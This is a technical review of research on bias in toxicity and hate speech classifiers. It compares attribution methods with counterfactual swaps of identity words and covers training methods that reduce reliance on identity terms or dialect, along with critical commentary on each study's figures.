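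To look for proxies, a researcher could keep patterns associated with both a group and a label. A program can easily check for "-in" spellings or a missing "are", but probably not for a modest tone. When a text contained several patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava usually removed them together, so they could attribute one pattern's effect to another. For toxic comments, they also tried a stricter version that removes one pattern and preserves the others. For a dialect, removing the features together measures reliance better, because features such as "yup" and "goin" may be redundant.

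## Attributions compared with measured unfairness

Planted shortcuts can test whether an attribution method finds a word that the classifier uses, but an auditor also needs to know whether a high attribution score on an identity word means that the classifier treats a group unfairly. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang and colleagues compared the scores of identity words with the effect of replacing those words.

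The study used comments from Civil Comments and Jigsaw, two collections labelled for toxicity, that mention a race (Black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). It tested 16 variants of attribution methods on BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on these comments, and on three language models given written instructions: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. It excluded models that write out their reasoning before answering, because most of the attribution went to the reasoning rather than the comment.

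### Reliance scores and swaps

For each comment, Wang and colleagues calculated two numbers. The first, the reliance score, is the attribution of whichever identity word has the largest absolute score. If two identity words score 0.1 and −0.3, the reliance score is −0.3. The second is individual unfairness, the size of the change in a prediction under a counterfactual swap:

IU(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x′)|

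Here f is the probability of the label that the classifier originally predicted, and the average is over the versions x′ that mention each of the other groups. If the classifier assigns a comment about Muslims a 0.8 probability of being toxic, and assigns the Christian and Jewish versions 0.5 and 0.6, the original comment's individual unfairness is 0.25.

They then computed the correlation between the two numbers separately for each combination of group and predicted label, and averaged the absolute values to get what they call the fairness correlation. Because this average ignores the sign of each correlation, even meaningless scores would give a value slightly above zero, probably a few hundredths for the race comments.

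The table shows results for race on Civil Comments. The last two columns give a standard measure of faithfulness, which is the average drop in the prediction, in percentage points, after masking the words that a method ranks highest. Methods marked "L2" combine a word's scores, one per embedding dimension, by taking their L2 norm instead of their sum.

| Method | Fairness correlation, BERT | Fairness correlation, Qwen3-4B | Drop after masking, BERT | Drop after masking, Qwen3-4B |
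|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.8 | 22.5 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.2 | 20.1 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| Gradient norm | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.7 | 14.2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.30 | 0.17 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
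| Shapley values (approximate) | 0.21 | 0.02 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| Gradient mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 11.4 |

Occlusion and the L2 methods also did well for most other models and groups, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these methods can identify biased predictions. That conclusion is too strong for Qwen3-4B, where the correlation of 0.32 means that a linear fit to the scores explains about 10% of the variation in unfairness, compared with 44% for the best method on BERT.

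Methods that average or add up the dimensions have to determine whether a word pushes the prediction up or down, and Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of these methods to errors in doing so. Signed scores are also harder to compare with individual unfairness, which ignores direction. If swapping the identity word lowers the probability by 0.3 in one comment and raises it by 0.3 in another, individual unfairness is 0.3 in both. A perfect signed score would be positive in the first and negative in the second, so its correlation with unfairness could be zero. This can't have been a large problem for BERT, because signed occlusion did almost as well as its absolute value.

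### Some agreement is built in

Occlusion and individual unfairness are both effects of changing a word. For a comment that contains "black", they are

occlusion = f("black") − f(no word)

individual unfairness = |f("black") − f("white")|

Occlusion and individual unfairness have the same first term. If the classifier gives the same probability with "white" as with the word removed, the two measures are equal in size, so a fairly high correlation between them is unsurprising. They differ when any mention of race changes the probability. For example, if the probability of "toxic" is 0.6 with either word and 0.3 with neither, occlusion is 0.3 and individual unfairness is zero.

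Gradients don't involve replacing a word, so their success is more informative. But their success may partly reflect differences in the model's confidence. Confident predictions tend to have low gradient norms whatever words they contain, and they also have low measured unfairness because a swap usually changes them very little. Wang and colleagues don't report how well confidence alone would have identified the biased predictions.

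Anyone with a list of identity words and suitable replacements can also measure individual unfairness directly by swapping the words, which takes one extra prediction for each alternative group. An attribution is more useful when a swap would produce nonsense, as in a comment about a historical event involving one particular group.

### Faithful methods were not better detectors

Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship between how faithful an attribution method is and how well it detects unfairness. On BERT, the most faithful method by the masking test was DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the layers. Masking its top words lowered the prediction by 16.1 points, but its fairness correlation was only 0.40. Attention weights had a higher fairness correlation of 0.62, although masking their top words lowered the prediction by only 4.5 points.

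They give two reasons. Faithfulness tests evaluate the ranking of every word, while the reliance score uses only the identity words. Faithfulness tests also mask words, whereas individual unfairness compares one group's words with another's.

Their figures for Qwen3-4B are less clear-cut. Across the 15 methods they tested on each model, the rank correlation between the masking test and the fairness correlation is about zero for BERT but 0.56 for Qwen3-4B. When they test faithfulness by keeping only the top words, the rank correlation is about 0.2 for both models. Faithfulness may therefore help somewhat on some models, but it is a poor basis for choosing a method to detect unfairness.

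### Choosing the fairest model

An organisation with several candidate classifiers might want to pick the one whose identity words have the lowest scores. Wang and colleagues tested this idea on the original version of each model and on versions they had trained or prompted to be less biased, for a total of seven versions of each BERT-type model and four of each language model. They used a validation set of 200 to 500 comments to rank the versions by average absolute reliance, then compared this ranking with average individual unfairness on separate test comments.

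Some attribution methods occasionally ranked the versions well, such as the gradient norm for race and religion on BERT. None consistently did as well as simply measuring individual unfairness on the validation set, which put the Qwen3-4B versions in exactly the right order. This measurement was also the best at finding the single fairest version, and it is usually faster than attribution methods such as occlusion, which took 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B.

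Reliance scores can be comparable within a model but not between models, because changing a model's training or instructions can also change the size of its attributions. Suppose every score in model A is ten times the comment's individual unfairness, and every score in model B is twice the unfairness. Within each model, the predictions with the highest scores are the most unfair. But if average unfairness is 1 point in A and 4 points in B, the average scores are 10 in A and 8 in B, so A looks less fair than B even though it is fairer.

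Occlusion scores are changes in probability, so a difference in scale is a less likely explanation for their failures. The difference between removing a word and swapping it may matter more. A classifier trained on swapped copies of each comment could learn to treat "black" and "white" alike while still changing its prediction when either word is removed. Its occlusion scores would then stay high after the unfairness was gone.

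Wang and colleagues also tried to predict group differences in accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates. No attribution-based measure did better than chance, but neither did the same differences measured on the validation set. The differences were evidently too unstable at this sample size for any method to predict, so the failure isn't specific to attributions.

### People and language models as judges

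Attributions may still help a person who reads them alongside the text. Wang and colleagues gave six annotators 48 comments that mention race, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B. The annotators first judged a comment's toxicity, then saw three attributions and rated how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias.

These ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 when annotators saw absolute occlusion scores, 0.40 when they saw attention weights and 0.34 when they saw signed occlusion scores. The correlation was only 0.12 for gradient times input with the L2 norm, although annotators found those attributions the easiest to interpret. An explanation that people find clear may therefore not help them detect unfairness. Four of the six annotators said unsigned scores were more helpful.

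With 48 comments, a correlation of 0.43 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.64, so the ranking of methods is uncertain. The study also reports no control condition in which people rated the model's bias without attributions. Some of the agreement could come from the comments themselves, which all mention race.

Another option is to ask a language model whether a prediction is biased. Wang and colleagues tested this on 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B. They asked Qwen3-4B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B whether stereotypes or biases about race had influenced each answer. In a second test, each model listed the five words that had most influenced the answer, and they flagged the prediction if the list included an identity word. For comparison, they flagged the half of the predictions with the highest gradient norms on identity words. Unfairness is in percentage points.

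| Judge | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient norm, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B flagged few of its own predictions, and the ones it flagged were fairer than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B's answers to the direct question were informative but missed most of the unfairness. The half of predictions with the highest gradient norms contained about 98% of the unfairness, though the effect of confidence may explain part of this result.

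Both judges are much weaker than the best current language models, so newer models might do better. The standard of comparison also favours attributions, because a judge that correctly objected that a model had treated dialect as a sign of aggression would be marked wrong if swapping the racial terms left the prediction unchanged.

### Identity words, not proxies

The same problem limits what Wang and colleagues' results can show about texts without protected terms. They selected comments that contained listed identity words, scored those words and measured unfairness by swapping them. If a classifier penalised "goin" and "yup" but ignored "black", both the reliance score and individual unfairness would be zero, no matter how badly it treated African American authors.

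They did test an incomplete list for gender, scoring only "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her" but measuring unfairness by swapping 222 words for each gender. The fairness correlations hardly changed, which they consider reassuring for cases where nobody can list every relevant word. But the missing words, like the pronouns, still came from a known list of gendered terms. The test doesn't show whether attributions would reveal a classifier's response to "assist" or to a missing "are".

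### Necessary or sufficient?

A single attribution score can also conceal the difference between two kinds of reliance. A classifier might flag "I hate women" because it flags almost any sentence containing "women", or because it recognises hatred directed at a group. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, give each word two scores to tell these apart:

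- **Necessity:** how often replacing the word changes the label from "hateful" to "not hateful".
- **Sufficiency:** how often the label stays "hateful" when the word remains but other words change.

A good hate speech classifier should treat "women" in "I hate women" as necessary but not sufficient for the hate speech label, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech and most sentences about women are harmless.

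To estimate the scores for each word, Balkır and colleagues made about 100 altered versions of the text, each with a random set of words replaced. They generated the replacements with a version of GPT-2 that they had trained on harmless comments. If they had trained it on ordinary data, it might have filled the gaps around "Muslims" with more abuse. A classifier would then be right to flag the altered text, but "Muslims" would wrongly appear sufficient for the flag.

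They trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets labeled for either hate speech or general abuse. They calculated the scores on openly hateful sentences from HateCheck, then tested the classifiers on neutral and positive sentences that mention the same groups. The table compares sufficiency with the share of these harmless sentences that each classifier flagged. It also gives the average SHAP score for "Muslims" in the hateful sentences.

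| Training data and label | "Women": sufficiency | "Women": harmless sentences flagged | "Muslims": sufficiency | "Muslims": harmless sentences flagged | "Muslims": SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% | 0.84 |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% | 0.39 |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% | 0.89 |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% | 0.37 |
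| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% | 0.95 |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% | 0.75 |

SHAP gives "Muslims" almost the same score in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers, although one flags 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims and the other flags 22%. Sufficiency clearly distinguishes the two classifiers. LIME gives "Muslims" a slightly negative score in the Davidson hate classifier, even though that classifier also flags 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims.

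SHAP and LIME are of some use here, although they do miss some differences in bias, and Balkır and colleagues conclude that they miss important ones. Over the 12 combinations of classifier and group, the correlation with the share of harmless sentences flagged is about 0.95 for sufficiency, 0.76 for SHAP and 0.62 for LIME. Sufficiency has an advantage similar to occlusion's in the comparison with swaps, because keeping "Muslims" and replacing the other words with harmless text produces sentences much like the ones in the test.

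Necessity scores point to a different fault, which is flagging text that isn't hate speech. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest average necessity scores and flagged 37% of sentences expressing dislike of objects such as cauliflower, while the Vidgen hate classifier had the highest scores and flagged none. The Founta abuse classifier also flagged 72% of abusive sentences aimed at individuals, such as "You make me sick." Those flags count as errors in HateCheck because the sentences aren't hate speech, but a classifier trained to find abuse is arguably right to flag them.

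To apply these scores to dialect, a researcher would have to treat all the dialect features in a text as one unit, since individual markers can be redundant. Sufficiency would then measure how often the classifier flags harmless sentences in the dialect, and necessity would measure how often rewriting a flagged sentence in standard English removes the flag.

### Identity terms had little effect on average

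A high score for identity words in selected examples doesn't establish that they are among a classifier's strongest cues. Ebert and colleagues checked this for a BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. They inserted words one at a time into 10,000 harmless comments and recorded the average rise in the probability of "toxic":

- For 13 identity terms from Dixon and colleagues' work, the average rise was 0.06.
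- For ten words with a strong statistical link to the "toxic" label in the training data, it was 0.31.
- For the ten words with the highest average gradient norms in toxic training comments, it was 0.41.

Masking the same words in toxic comments produced the same order, with average drops of 0.12, 0.22 and 0.34. Gradient norms therefore identified influential words better than counting words and labels did. These words are not necessarily evidence of bias, because the most influential words in a toxicity classifier should be insults.

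An average of 0.06 also doesn't show that the classifier treats every group fairly, because the standard deviation across the 13 terms was 0.08, so one or two could have had much larger effects. The classifier gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a toxicity probability of 0.85.

Ebert and colleagues grouped the 487 test comments containing "gay" by their highest-scoring words. Some groups consisted of harmless comments in which words such as "homosexual" and "LGBT" also scored highly. The classifier had apparently learned that "gay" is usually harmless in discussions of sexuality. The researchers suggest that any harmless examples added to the training data should come from other contexts.

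Their method also found a pattern that nobody had listed. More than 1% of the test comments were automatic messages beginning "redirect talk:". The classifier treated this phrase as a strong sign that a comment was harmless, although neither word alone was strongly linked to the label. But because the method ignores word order, it can't distinguish grammatical patterns that use the same words.

### Sensitivity to a concept

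A classifier can use information that doesn't belong to any one word, such as the sentiment of a sentence. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) measured how a classifier uses sentiment with TCAV, the method that helped participants in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment. The study tested a RoBERTa toxicity classifier whose developers had already trained it to make fewer errors on harmless comments about identity groups.

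They defined a concept with short sentences, such as "They are" followed by one of 100 very negative adjectives. They averaged the classifier's internal vectors for random sets of these sentences to get concept vectors v. For each of 1,000 random tweets, they computed the gradient g of the label's score with respect to the tweet's internal vector. The TCAV score is the share of tweets for which g · v is positive, meaning that moving the tweet's vector slightly towards the concept raises the label's score.

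For "toxic", the average TCAV score was 0.87 for very negative adjectives, 0.47 for negative ones and zero for neutral and positive ones. This pattern is sensible, but it changed when a group's name replaced "they". With "gay people", "Black people" or "Muslims", the classifier remained sensitive even to very positive adjectives, so adding "Black people are wonderful" to a conversation would tend to make it look more toxic. With "disabled people", even very negative adjectives had no such effect, which suggests that the classifier would miss some abuse of disabled people.

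A TCAV score measures how often the concept raises a label's score, not by how much, so a tiny increase in every tweet would give the maximum of 1. The researchers therefore also added the sentences about "they" to tweets. The very negative sentences raised the probability of "toxic" by 0.22 on average, which confirmed the sensitivity to negative sentiment in general.

Nejadgholi and colleagues state that their method can't assess fairness towards the people who write the texts. Their concepts depend on sentences that name a group, and no such sentence represents a dialect. A concept defined using tweets in African American English would also include the tweets' topics and tone, unless the tweets were matched with standard English versions.

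### Words that also predict the group

Haque, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations*, deal directly with proxies. They call it direct bias when a model's most important words include a protected term such as "Muslim", and indirect bias when they include other words associated with the group, such as "quran". To look for indirect bias without a list of words, they compare two models:

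1. Train one transformer to predict the label and a helper to predict the group, using the same texts.
2. Add up each model's attention weights to get one score per word.
3. Take the top k% of words from each model and divide the number they share by the number in either set.
4. Repeat this for different values of k, plot the results and measure the area under the curve.

An area of 1 means the models always choose the same words. Haque and colleagues treat a diagonal line, with an area of 0.5, as the boundary below which there is no indirect bias.

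One of the datasets contains 33,600 Amazon book reviews, with each reviewer's gender inferred from their name. Most of the reviews don't mention it. A small BERT-type model was 92% accurate at predicting whether a review was positive, and the area was 0.72. The model's demographic parity difference (DPD) was 0.19, but women's reviews were also about 20 percentage points more likely to be positive than men's. A classifier that was right 92% of the time about both labels in both groups would have a DPD of about 0.84 × 0.20 = 0.17, so most of the observed difference is compatible with equal error rates.

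An earlier draft of the paper gives examples of the overlapping words. In one positive review that ChatGPT wrote from a woman's perspective, the helper associated "narrative" and "characters" with female reviewers. But attention to these words doesn't show that they changed the predicted sentiment.

The overlap measure has the same weakness as Liu and colleagues' comparison of explainers. Haque and colleagues trained the helper on data in which women's reviews were more often positive, so the helper could use words such as "great" to predict gender.

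The boundary of 0.5 is also hard to justify. If both models chose words at random, the expected overlap for a proportion k would be about k/(2 − k), which gives an area of 2 ln 2 − 1, about 0.39. Real models probably overlap more than this regardless of task, because they start from the same pretrained weights and may favour the same punctuation and special tokens. A third model trained on an unrelated task would show how much overlap to expect, but the paper reports no such comparison.

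Results on a hate speech dataset add to the doubt. Resampling the training data reduced the TPR gap between comments about Black and white people from 0.18 to 0.02, but the area fell only from 0.717 to 0.709. Haque and colleagues take this to mean the model still makes biased decisions about individual comments. The overlap may instead be mostly unrelated to whatever caused the gap. Replacing the shared words in the test comments and measuring how much the predictions change would help decide between these explanations.

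## Training models to rely less on identity-linked words

Even if unfair predictions tend to have high attribution scores on identity words, something else in the text could be causing the unfairness. Researchers can test this by training the classifier to rely less on those words. If its reliance on them causes the disparity between groups, the disparity should shrink. Most people who have tried this wanted to repair a classifier, but their results are also evidence about the attributions.

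### Penalising attributions

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights to minimise a task loss, which is large when the classifier gives the correct labels low probabilities. An attribution penalty adds a second term:

L = L_task + αL_attribution

In the simplest version, L_attribution is the sum of a(i)² over the identity words in a text, where a(i) is the attribution of word i. Squaring penalises positive and negative scores alike, and penalises a score of 0.3 nine times as much as a score of 0.1. The constant α determines how much accuracy training will give up to bring the scores closer to zero. Training also has to compute how a small change in each of the classifier's weights would change the attributions, which is hard for methods such as sampled Shapley values.

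Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, penalised integrated gradients in a convolutional toxicity classifier trained on about 96,000 Wikipedia comments. The average attribution score of "gay" fell from 0.272 to 0.000. The predicted probability that "I am gay" was toxic fell from 0.915 to 0.141, while for "I am straight" it rose from 0.085 to 0.144.

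They compared the penalty to replacing every identity term with the same placeholder. The last two columns of the table give Dixon and colleagues' equality differences on template sentences such as "Being … is wonderful" and "I hate …".

| Training | F1, all comments | False positives, share of comments with identity terms | False positive difference, templates | False negative difference, templates |
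|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 1.1% | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Placeholder | 0.607 | 0.8% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty | 0.752 | 0.8% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The placeholder gets two perfect scores because it makes all versions of a template identical. The penalty seems to have had a similar effect. Before the penalty, the words whose embeddings were closest to that of "gay" were mostly insults and swear words. Afterwards, the closest was the padding token, which only fills out short texts. If identity terms all behave like padding, swapping them changes nothing, so a near-perfect result on the templates is unsurprising.

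The change on real comments was much smaller. Among comments with identity terms, the penalty removed about three false positives per thousand and left the share of false negatives almost unchanged. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier pays less attention to an identity term even when someone uses it as an insult.

### False positives in news articles

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, applied the same idea to BERT, with penalties based on occlusion and on sampling-and-occlusion. Suppose "Muslims" raises the hate score by 2 next to hostile words and lowers it by 2 next to friendly ones. The occlusion penalty penalises both effects. Sampling-and-occlusion averages the word's effect over different neighbouring words, so the two effects can cancel out, and the classifier can still use the word in combination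 with its context.

They trained classifiers on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They then ran the classifiers on New York Times articles containing the penalised words. They assumed that none of these articles was hateful, so they counted every flag as a false positive. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments with code based largely on the original. Each cell gives the original result, then the replication, in percent.

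| Training | F1 on Gab | News articles flagged, Gab classifier | News articles flagged, Stormfront classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 / 60.1 | 22.2 / 29.5 | 7.7 / 8.1 |
| Identity words deleted | 63.4 / 57.8 | 10.2 / 15.7 | 7.5 / 6.5 |
| Occlusion penalty | 64.1 / 56.5 | 10.6 / 9.8 | 4.6 / 7.4 |
| Sampling-and-occlusion penalty | 69.5 / 64.2 | 16.8 / 25.4 | 4.6 / 9.1 |

For Gab, all three remedies reduced false positives in both studies. For Stormfront, the benefit of the sampling-and-occlusion penalty did not replicate. Results varied by several points between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

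Deleting identity-linked words reduces the number of news articles flagged about as much as penalising the classifier's reliance on them, but the classifier misses less hate speech with the penalty. With a stronger sampling-and-occlusion penalty, Kennedy and colleagues' Gab classifier flagged 9.9% of the articles, about the same as after deletion, but found 69.4% of the hateful posts instead of 60.1%.

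They also looked at how the words' importance rankings changed. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places, while "poisoned" and "blamed" each rose by about 300. They concluded that the classifier had learned from the context of identity terms. But "stayed" rose 5,606 places and "alive" 1,013, putting both in the top 20, and neither word has much to do with hate. The penalty only discourages the classifier from relying on the listed words, so it can still learn to rely on any other word that predicts the label, including proxies for the same groups.

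Another limitation of the news test is that it combines all the groups. False positives could fall by the same amount for every group and leave the differences between them unchanged. The test also contains no attacks, so it can't show whether a classifier detects attacks on some groups better than others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four current language models on HateCheck sentences that differed only in the identity term. All four had a balanced accuracy of at least 95%, yet changing the term reversed between 0.9% and 10.5% of their verdicts on hateful sentences. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed 32 attacks on women, including "Women are just so sickening."

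### One gap can shrink while another grows

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang and colleagues measured several disparities before and after adding a penalty. For each fairness measure, they chose the value of α that best balanced accuracy and fairness on validation data. The table shows results for BERT on comments about Black and white people, with two versions of an integrated gradients penalty. One penalises the size of a word's summed score and the other its L2 norm. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

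| Measure | No penalty | Penalty on sum | Penalty on L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Difference in false positive rates | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Difference in false negative rates | 8.9 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Accuracy | 79.0 | 78.0–78.6 | 77.7–78.1 |

The false negative gap shrank by more than half, at a cost of about one point of accuracy or less. However, the false positive gap more than tripled, which is the wrong direction for anyone worried about the removal of harmless comments. (Two pairs of these figures are identical to two decimal places in the original, so there may be a copying error.)

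With other attribution methods, the false negative gap between groups again shrank most consistently. The accuracy gap also shrank for gender, and all three gaps shrank for religion. Penalising only a few pronouns instead of the full list of gendered words worked slightly less well but lowered accuracy less.

Wang and colleagues note that earlier work by Dimanov and others, which tuned the penalty for accuracy alone, had less encouraging results. They think their choice of α explains the difference. If so, their success depends partly on measuring the disparity during development, and someone who tracked only the attributions might have chosen a different α and ended up with a less fair classifier.

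The same study has better evidence on whether identity words cause the group differences. Training BERT on extra copies of the comments with the racial terms swapped reduced individual unfairness from 3.2 to 0.5 points, so naming a different race made almost no difference to the prediction. Yet the false negative gap grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points and the false positive gap from 0.5 to 5.9. Since swapping the racial terms had so little effect, they can hardly explain gaps of that size. The main causes must be something else, perhaps the topics of the comments or the kinds of insult they contain.

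Combining swapped copies with a penalty on gradient times input reduced individual unfairness to 0.001 points. Wang and colleagues consider such combinations promising but don't report the accuracy of these classifiers. A classifier that gave every comment the same probability would have an individual unfairness of zero.

### Lower attributions without lower reliance

A penalty can also change the attributions without changing how much the classifier relies on the words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, studied the reverse of the identity-word penalty. They trained BigBird-based sentiment classifiers to give high attributions to words that people consider relevant, then scored the words with other methods to check whether the classifiers relied on them more.

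Training on the attention weights of the top layer raised the chance that a relevant word outscored an irrelevant one from 36% to 79%, as measured by those same weights. The chance stayed at 58% when measured with DecompX, which covers all the layers. Evidently, the classifier could combine information from other words in the lower layers and then direct its top-layer attention to the relevant ones.

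These classifiers nevertheless did slightly better on unfamiliar reviews. Average F1 on one collection rose from 91.0 to 93.1, mainly because fewer training runs went badly. A higher score after training with a penalty is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has stopped using the wrong words.

Ferreira and colleagues closed the loophole by penalising attention rollout, which also covers all the layers, and requiring the penalty term to stay very low. The DecompX figure then rose to 77%, which also indicated that reliance had shifted. But F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on the original kind of review, and it also fell on unfamiliar reviews.

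A model trained with a penalty on identity words can lower the penalised score while still relying on those words. After Wang and colleagues penalised attention to racial terms, attention weights became much worse at identifying unfair predictions, while occlusion and gradient norms remained useful. A developer who penalises one kind of score should therefore check the result with another kind or, better, swap the identity words and see whether the prediction changes.

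### When there is no list of words

None of these penalties helps when the only clue to the group is the author's style, because someone has to list the words to penalise. Liu and colleagues designed Debiased-TC for their tweets, where this is the problem. It needs the group of each training author but no word list:

1. A recurrent network called the corrector reads a text and gives each word a weight. The weights add up to one.
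2. It multiplies each word's embedding by its weight and passes the result to two classifiers, one for the label and one for the author's group.
3. Each classifier trains to reduce its own loss.
4. The corrector trains to reduce L_label − L_group, so it favours weights that help the label classifier and hinder the group classifier.

Ideally, "love" keeps a high weight and "goin" gets a low one. The table shows the DPD in percentage points after training on the 4:1 data, without and with the corrector. The last column shows the effect of balancing the data with extra tweets instead.

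| Task and group | CNN, without / with corrector | RNN, without / with corrector | RNN, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 32.5 / 0.7 | 34.6 / 0.5 | 10.2 |
| Mention, race | 25.2 / 0.6 | 24.0 / 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Mention, gender | 10.8 / 3.5 | 9.5 / 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Mention, age | 12.5 / 5.1 | 10.2 / 5.2 | 1.3 |
| Hate speech, race | 57.9 / 46.5 | 55.0 / 46.7 | 53.1 |

Compared with balancing, the corrector did better on race and worse on gender and age. Neither method helped much on the hate speech task, where the groups' tweets may come from different source datasets. The corrector raised the CNN's accuracy on sentiment from 61.4% to 63.6% but lowered the RNN's accuracy on the gender and age tasks by about two points.

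The DPD of 0.7 makes the sentiment result look better than it is. The CNN's false positive rates still differed between the groups by 6.1 points and its false negative rates by 4.6. Because half of each group's test tweets are positive, the DPD can be this low only if the same group has higher rates of both errors. The two differences then nearly cancel, giving (6.1 − 4.6)/2 ≈ 0.7. The classifier is therefore about five points less accurate for that group. Both error-rate gaps are still much smaller than the original 23.6 and 41.5 points.

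Liu and colleagues also tried giving rare combinations of group and label more weight in training, but this had almost no effect. On sentiment, the RNN's results were identical to two decimal places with and without the weights. With a 4:1 ratio, the formula P(Y)/P(Y|G) gives each happy tweet by a white author a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each sad one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which balances the labels within the group. This should make dialect much less useful for predicting the label, just as adding tweets does. Liu and colleagues argue that equal weights are too crude because many tweets contain no sign of the author's group. An error in applying the weights seems at least as likely, since adding tweets has the same weakness and worked well on the mention tasks.

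The drop in DPD doesn't show which features the original classifiers relied on, because the corrector changes the weight of every word and the label classifier learns again from the reweighted words. The comparison also lacks a corrector trained without the group classifier, which would show how much of the improvement comes from hiding the group and how much from adding another network.

### Training against dialect

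Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to remove dialect from a classifier's internal vectors instead of reweighting words. They first trained a recurrent network to detect abuse. They then alternated between training a second model to recognise African American English (AAE) from the network's vectors and training the network to keep predicting the abuse label while bringing the second model's output as close as possible to 50%.

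On the Founta data, the share of harmless AAE tweets that the network classified as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%. The researchers also tested 20,000 other tweets from users who mostly wrote AAE. They assumed these tweets were harmless, and the share classified as abusive fell from 16.4% to 14.3%. Overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

On the Davidson data, the share of harmless AAE tweets that the network classified as offensive rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. That rise means little because it amounts to about two tweets. Annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE test tweets as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones.

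Xia and colleagues don't report false positive rates for other dialects, so even the improvement on the Founta data might not mean that the disparity shrank. If the network had become less likely to flag tweets in general, the rate for white-aligned tweets would have fallen too. The opponent's accuracy also dropped by only 2 to 10 points during training. Removing more of the dialect information made abuse detection much worse, presumably because dialect and abuse overlap so much in the labels.

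Zhou and colleagues tried other automated methods on RoBERTa with the Founta data. In one, they trained a simple model to predict toxicity from a tweet's dialect alone. They combined its predictions with RoBERTa's during training, so that RoBERTa would gain little from learning what dialect already predicts, and then discarded the simple model. In another, they kept only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for RoBERTa, because easy examples are more likely to contain shortcuts. The table shows the results in percent. The middle two columns are for tweets without toxicity labels, from users who reported their own race.

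| Training | False positives, AAE | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8 | 12.6 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| With dialect-only model | 16.1 | 12.6 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| Hardest third | 13.7 | 11.7 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| Random third | 16.7 | 13.2 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| Relabelled data | 12.7 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 3.7 |

Keeping the hardest third of the training examples reduced false positives on African American English (AAE), but it narrowed the difference between Black and white authors no more than keeping a random third did.

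Suppressing one shortcut can also strengthen another. When Zhou and colleagues used a simple model based on swear words instead of dialect, false positives on tweets with swear words fell from 65% to 44%. But false positives on tweets that mentioned a minority group inoffensively rose from 10% to 14%, and overall accuracy dropped from 94.2% to 89.7%.

### Correcting the labels

The last row of the table comes from relabeling the data. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets into white-aligned English. If a tweet was labeled "toxic" but a classifier classified its translation as harmless, they changed the label to "harmless". They relabeled 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets, or 12%. Retraining on the new labels reduced the difference between Black and white authors by about a third, more than any of the automated methods did.

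Part of this effect probably comes from swearing rather than dialect. In one of the paper's examples, "forget about yo ass" became "forget about you", so the translation removed the word most likely to trigger a classifier. The procedure also changed only AAE labels, and only from toxic to harmless. White-aligned tweets with friendly swearing therefore kept any toxic labels they had, and some real abuse in AAE may have been mislabeled as harmless. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels, they agreed with 84% on average.

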